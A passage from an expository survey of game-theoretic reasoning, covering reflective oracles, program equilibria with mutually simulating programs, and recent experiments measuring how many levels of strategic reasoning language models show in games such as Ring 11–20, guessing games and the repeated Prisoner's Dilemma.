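A reflective oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold in the query. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and yes would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, and no would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Players in matching games resolve the same kind of circularity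 by randomising, and the existence proofs for reflective oracles and for Nash equilibria both use fixed-point theorems.

With such an oracle, a program can compute a best response to a mixture of all the programs in the class, so the best response is also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove this for every prior whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The class also contains every computable strategy. Each agent can therefore have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the actual strategies of other agents that are just as powerful and reason in the same way.

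Even with a grain of truth, an agent that doesn't know its environment may play badly because it stops exploring too early. The paper's convergence result for unknown environments therefore applies to agents that use Thompson sampling. They pick one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. These agents come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

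*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improves the proofs and extends the oracles from yes-or-no outputs to larger sets of actions and observations. It also uses the extended oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. "Limit-computable" means that a program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell at any given moment whether they have settled. These agents are therefore closer to being computable than agents that need an oracle no program can approximate in this way, but the procedure still doesn't finish.

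The agents must also consult the same oracle. In the coordination game with the equilibria (*u*, *l*) and (*d*, *r*), each player needs to ask whether the other will aim for (*u*, *l*) with a probability above one quarter. One oracle may answer yes to both players, who then play (*u*, *l*), while another may answer no to both, who then play (*d*, *r*). Both oracles are correct about the agents that consult them. If Ann used one and Bob the other, they would miscoordinate, so a shared oracle acts as a mediator.

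### Programs that read or run each other

An agent doesn't need to learn another's strategy by observation if it can read the other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the text of the other before it chooses. Suppose both players submit this program for a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects):

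*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This makes the pair a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the other player could limit them to.

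Comparing texts is fragile. If Bob's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, although nothing important has changed. Ann's program would do better to check what Bob's program does, for example by running it on her own code and copying the result. But if Bob's program does the same, hers runs his, which runs hers, and so on forever.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple remedy in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice. Each program in the chain runs another one with a probability of 1 − ε, so the chain reaches at least *n* nested calls with a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ. The expected number of nested calls is

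$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^n=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The average chain has 19 calls for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.05, fewer than 0.6% of chains reach 100 calls, and the chance that a chain never ends is zero. When a chain ends, the last program cooperates, the program that called it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Two such programs therefore always cooperate, even if different people wrote them or they use different values of ε.

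The chain works like a belief hierarchy that the program computes only as far as it needs to. Each run takes finitely many steps, but no maximum is fixed in advance, so neither program has to assume that the other reasons through fewer levels than it does.

We can also check whether Bob could exploit Ann's program. Suppose he submits one that cooperates with probability *q* against hers. Hers then cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. If the real run and the simulated run use separate random numbers, Bob's expected payoff is

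$$3qc+(1-q)\big(5c+1-c\big)=1+4\varepsilon+(3-5\varepsilon)\,q-(1-\varepsilon)\,q^2.$$

If Bob always defects, he gets 1 + 4ε, which is 1.2 for ε = 0.05. If he always cooperates, he gets 3, and no other value of *q* gives him more as long as ε is at most one third. The argument assumes that Bob's program behaves the same when Ann's program simulates it as it does in the actual game. If it could detect the simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the game.

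Adding a third player can make the simulations multiply without end. If each program runs both of the others and cooperates only if they do, each call leads to two more, except when the program cooperates blindly. The average is therefore 2(1 − ε) further calls per call. The expected total is infinite unless ε is above one half, but with ε that high, the programs would cooperate blindly most of the time. With ε = 0.05 and separate random numbers in every run, the simulations would end only about 5% of the time.

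## How many steps language models reason about other players

The designer of an interactive POMDP chooses how many levels of other agents it will model. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained to follow instructions, has no such setting, so researchers have to infer its level from its choices, as they do with people.

### What a test needs

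An experimenter can infer a player's level from its choice only if every level chooses differently, which isn't the case in many games. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two agents who divide a pool of items. Each asks for a bundle, and they get what they asked for only if the bundles are compatible. The best response is always to ask for everything the other agent leaves. A level-1 player therefore asks for whatever the level-0 player didn't, and a level-2 player asks for exactly what the level-0 player did, so the experimenter can't tell levels 0 and 2 apart.

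Let $a_0$ be the anchor and $a_k$ the best response to $a_{k-1}$. Zhang and Sarkar call a game distinguishable up to level *K* if

$$a_i\neq a_j\quad\text{whenever } 0\le i<j\le K.$$

No finite game can do this for every level, because the choices run out and the sequence has to repeat.

A language model may also have learned the answer during training. Researchers have published work on the guessing game and the 11–20 game for decades, and the training text probably includes much of it.

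Zhang and Sarkar's Ring 11–20 game avoids both problems. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives it. Players get 10 extra if they ask for exactly 3 less than their left-hand neighbour, and 3 extra if they ask for exactly 7 more than their right-hand neighbour. Someone who ignores the neighbours asks for 20. If both neighbours ask for 20, the best response is 17. The best response to 17 is 14, and the best response to 14 is 11. But if both neighbours ask for 11, then 8 pays only 18, 20 pays 20, and 18 pays 21. The choices from level 0 to level 9 are therefore

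$$20,\ 17,\ 14,\ 11,\ 18,\ 15,\ 12,\ 19,\ 16,\ 13.$$

A model that keeps subtracting 3 would wrongly answer 8 at level 4. Zhang and Sarkar left out level 10 because the sequence returns to 20 there. They also adapted three existing games.

| Game | Payoffs | Choices from level 0 to level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 11–20 game | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, …, 50 |
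| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid; the higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 |
| Nash demand game | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the demands total at most 20; otherwise the lower demand pays 80% and the other nothing | 20, 19, …, 11, 9 |

In these games, a model could work out the first step and then repeat it, except for the last step of the Nash demand game. Correct answers in Ring 11–20 are therefore better evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

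### Opponents whose level the prompt describes

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition, the prompt described an opponent at a level from 0 to 9, so the correct answer was the choice for one level higher, from 1 to 10. Each model played each game 20 times against each opponent.

DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma gave the exact answer in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was at most one level off in more than 90% of trials in every game. When the correct level was above 4, Sonnet usually played one level too low.

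The wording of the prompts changes at the same point. They describe opponents up to level 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but give only the level number for higher-level opponents. A model that read "Level 5" and played like a level-5 player, instead of best-responding to one, would make the same mistake as Sonnet. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the level.

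The models also wrote down their reasoning steps before choosing. Sonnet's steps were almost all correct best responses, but it took the wrong number of them. So its problem was counting levels, not calculating what a player at the next level would do.

The choices also matched the written reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each text without seeing the final choice and extracted what the tested model expected its opponent to choose. The level implied by this expectation nearly always matched the level of the tested model's own choice. The true agreement may be lower, because Zhang and Sarkar had to leave out trials where they couldn't determine one of the two levels, which is more likely to happen when the reasoning is muddled than when it is clear.

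In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player's level depends on both her ability and her beliefs about the opponent. In this experiment, the prompt fixes the opponent's level, so a correct answer against a level-*b* opponent suggests that the language model can take at least *b* + 1 steps. These language models can therefore take up to nine or ten steps when a prompt tells them how many they need, but the experiment doesn't measure how many they would take without being told.

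### Opponents known only from their past choices

In another condition, the prompt doesn't describe the opponent, but the model can look up 30 of the opponent's earlier choices. The opponent usually makes the choice for its level but sometimes deviates at random, less often when the deviation would lower its payoff more. Accuracy now differs greatly between games, as the table shows for the histories with the least randomness.

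| Game | Models' accuracy, level described | Models' accuracy, history only | Accuracy of a player who best-responds to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed 11–20 game | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply when models have to infer the opponent's level. But they count an answer as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most frequent choice. A player who wants to earn as much as possible should respond to all the opponent's choices in the history, which can lead to a different answer.

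In the all-pay auction, for example, the sampling rule makes a level-3 opponent bid 3 with a probability of about 63%, 4 with 23% and 5 with 9%. Against this opponent, the supposedly correct bid of 4 has an expected payoff of 5.0, compared with 5.9 for a bid of 5.

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for every opponent. It shows how often Zhang and Sarkar would count a player as correct if that player knew the opponent's exact probabilities and always maximised expected payoff. In the Nash demand game, such a player would never be correct, and the models almost never were. We would therefore expect good play to produce the low scores seen in the two worst games.

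In another example, from the changed 11–20 game, a level-9 opponent asks for 52 about 76% of the time. The supposedly correct response, 50, earns about 68.3 on average, but asking for 70 earns 70 for certain. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 choice.

In Ring 11–20, the models scored higher than a best-responding player would. In some trials, they seem to have responded only to the opponent's most frequent choice, although this earned them less.

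This condition also requires little depth, because once Ann has a record of Bob's choices, she needs only a first-order belief to respond to them, whatever his level. The share of trials in which a model's written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice ranged from 6% (Sonnet) to 66% (DeepSeek). All four models were more accurate in these trials, but the same scoring rule determines accuracy. That rule favours expecting a single choice, and such reasoning may simply lead a model to do so.

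Predicting an opponent's choice and responding well to it are separate tasks. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a finding by Akata and colleagues that models can coordinate better when the prompt asks them to predict their partner's move first. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compares models' probabilities before and after they write out their reasoning. Against three simple opponents, the model was more likely to identify the opponent and choose the best action after writing out its reasoning. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the model did better without the written reasoning.

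### Recall and calculation

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of memory by filling payoff tables with random numbers. The games are zero-sum, and the model must give a randomised strategy for each player. An answer counts as a success if each player could gain, on average, less than a tenth of the range of payoffs by switching to a best response.

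Nie and colleagues' main model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered perfectly on well-known games with their usual names. With random payoff tables, it succeeded in 34% of games with two strategies for each player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though they counted the best of four attempts. Always choosing the single strategy with the best worst case succeeds in 72%, 74% and 28% of these games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the model's success in the smallest games from 34% to 10%.

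These results are strong evidence that this model recalled answers to familiar games, but we can't infer much from them about larger models. The model has only nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and it had to answer in a strict numerical format. A version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters gave a valid answer only 8% of the time, so Nie and colleagues don't treat its results as a test of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar also cite Georgousis and colleagues, who changed the payoffs of familiar games and found that models kept playing the original solution.

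Another experiment by Nie and colleagues tests elimination almost directly. They trained the nine-billion-parameter model on solved games with two or three strategies for each player. They then tested it on games with three strategies for each player, plus nine more that iterated elimination would remove. The trained model succeeded in 95% of these games, but in only 7% of games that required it to consider all twelve strategies.

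The model can ignore strategies that iterated elimination removes. It may eliminate them round by round, or it may have learned to ignore rows and columns with obviously bad payoffs. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making the dominated strategies look attractive until the last round of elimination.

### The levels that models choose by themselves

Some experiments leave the model to predict what its opponents will do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 guessing-game experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models picked about 18 on average, compared with 37 for people. If level-0 players pick 50, a guess of 18 lies between level 2 and level 3. The models would have done better against people by reasoning less deeply.

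A low guess can reflect a model's ability or its forecast of what the other players will guess. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) separates these explanations by changing only whether the prompt describes the opponents as humans or as other AI models. If a model guesses lower against AI models, the difference must come from its forecast. Zhang and Sarkar cite a result by Kader and Lee that is open to a similar ambiguity. In a family of two-person guessing games, Kader and Lee place models trained for reasoning near level 3 and humans below level 2.

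Teo instead varied the size of the model, testing six versions of Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as the models got larger. Each version's guesses clustered on one or two numbers, whereas human guesses are spread across several levels. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, only scattered the guesses around the same number. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed level that it associates with the type of game.

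Two of the six versions don't fit the pattern. The largest always picked 44.44, two thirds of two thirds of 100, which is a level-2 choice if the anchor is 100 but not even a level-1 choice if the anchor is 50. The version with three billion parameters picked about 0.91 when Teo stored each parameter with four bits, but 44.51 with eight bits and 39.16 with sixteen. Its apparent level therefore depends heavily on the number of bits per parameter, which shouldn't affect how it reasons about others.

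Teo's paper is a working draft, and Qwen 2.5 is much older than the Qwen 3.6 model that Zhang and Sarkar tested. Zhang and Sarkar's results contradict the idea that language models in general can reason at only one level, since newer models changed their answers almost step by step with the opponent's level. These newer models may still have a preferred level when the prompt includes no information about the opponent.

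### The last round

Teo also looked for backward induction in a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players divide 20 tokens between themselves and a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do. Human contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution in the final round when the prompt had announced that round.

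Teo takes this as evidence that the models don't perform backward induction. But in the last round, keeping all the tokens strictly dominates contributing, and a player can work this out without backward induction or any beliefs about the other players. Unless the models made a very basic mistake, they were probably not trying to maximise their own tokens, in which case we can't infer their depth of reasoning from the payoffs in the instructions.

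The same problem affects *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a much larger study that tests 25 models in 38 games. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts stated that there would be ten rounds. The models' cooperation rates differed widely.

| Model | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in the last round |
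|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in the first round, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in the first round, above 54% up to the ninth | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% in every round | Below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano behaved as backward induction predicts, but so would a model that ignored the future and treated each round as a separate game. Claude mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to such decisions.

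Affonso tested Gemini 3 Pro only against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs, cooperating through the ninth round and defecting in the tenth is a best response to tit-for-tat, because an earlier defection loses more in the next round than it gains. A player who expects tit-for-tat needs only a first-order belief to play this way. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure to reason back from the tenth round to the ninth, although it looks like one.

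Backward induction also requires players to know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% over 15 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the prompts didn't mention how long the game would last. The first version compared this behaviour with backward induction, a mistake the second version corrects. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), games could end at random after any round. An OpenAI model always cooperated even when the chance of ending after each round was 75%, which leaves little time to benefit from cooperating.

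A better test would compare games that take different numbers of rounds of elimination to solve but give models the same reasons to be fair or generous. Kneeland's ring games are a similar test for people.

### Models facing one another

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, put 50 copies of the same model into one game. Each copy has a private value $\theta$, spread evenly between 0 and 49, and decides whether to join a project at a price *p*. If *N* copies join, each of them gets

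$$\theta+\beta N-p,$$

and the others get nothing. The larger $\beta$ is, the more each copy's decision depends on what it expects from the rest. In equilibrium, a copy joins if its value is above a threshold that depends on the price.

Liu and colleagues compare the results only with equilibrium, but we can also work out what level-*k* players would do. If the others join when their values are above $\theta_{k-1}$, a player who joins can expect $50-\theta_{k-1}$ participants, including itself. The threshold at the next level is therefore

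$$\theta_k=p-\beta\,(50-\theta_{k-1}).$$

Each step of reasoning multiplies the distance from the equilibrium threshold by $\beta$. After two steps, a sixteenth of the initial distance is left if $\beta$ is 0.25, but more than half is left if $\beta$ is 0.75.

The table compares these predictions with GPT-5's results when it saw no earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues rescale prices to run from 0, where everyone joins in equilibrium, to 5, where nobody does. The level-*k* figures hold for any anchor that doesn't depend on the price.

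| | Participants lost per unit of price, $\beta$ = 0.25 | Participants lost per unit of price, $\beta$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Level 2 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Equilibrium | 10 | 10 |

GPT-5's results lie between level 1 and level 2 in both cases. If the data are the copies' forecasts of participation, as parts of the paper describe them, the levels would be one higher. Equilibrium predicts the results much less accurately, especially when $\beta$ is 0.75. Liu and colleagues see the larger deviation from equilibrium at 0.75 as a sign that the model's reasoning breaks down when players depend more on each other, but a player who always takes the same small number of steps would produce the same pattern.

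Iterated elimination is compatible with these results but predicts little. At the lowest price with $\beta$ = 0.75, Liu and colleagues' fitted line puts the number of copies that joined at about 34. Equilibrium predicts 50, while two rounds of elimination imply only that at least 22 will join.

Liu and colleagues then let the copies see earlier prices and participation. They argue that if a model reasons its way to equilibrium, only the current price should matter. If it extrapolates from past data, it should do better when prices rise or fall steadily than when they jump around. For $\beta$ = 0.25, three rounds of history brought participation to within about 0.8 of equilibrium when prices rose steadily, but the typical deviation was 7.3 when prices jumped around in a narrowing range. They conclude that the model extrapolates.

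Their own data make this conclusion less certain. When prices jumped around in a widening range, three rounds of history cut the deviation from 17.2 to 3.3. When the copies saw no history, the deviation ranged from about 6 to 17 depending on the order of prices, which shouldn't have mattered. Either something other than the use of history differed between these conditions, or the results are very noisy.

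Using history can also be rational. The equilibrium threshold is the best choice only if the other players use it too. If they don't, a player should learn from what they did at similar prices. When prices trend steadily, the most recent ones are more similar to the current price.

Other evidence also points to low levels. Zhang and Sarkar cite a benchmark that fits level-*k* and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices. Allowing levels above 4 does not improve the fit. But no single theory predicts all the results. Affonso reports that language models come close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, a familiar game they could have learned about from text. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates even in the last round of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Equilibrium, elimination and level-*k* reasoning all rule out this cooperation for a player who cares only about its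 own points.

Affonso tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly ran one trial for each game and opponent, and did not have the nine most capable models play each other. Affonso, Teo, Liu and colleagues, and Zhang and Sarkar tested none of the strongest models available in October 2026. Most earlier studies also used models without tools or extended reasoning, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model that can write and run programs could carry out iterated elimination exactly, even for payoff tables too large to work through in text.

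Results from older models may not carry over to newer ones, even from the same company. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.
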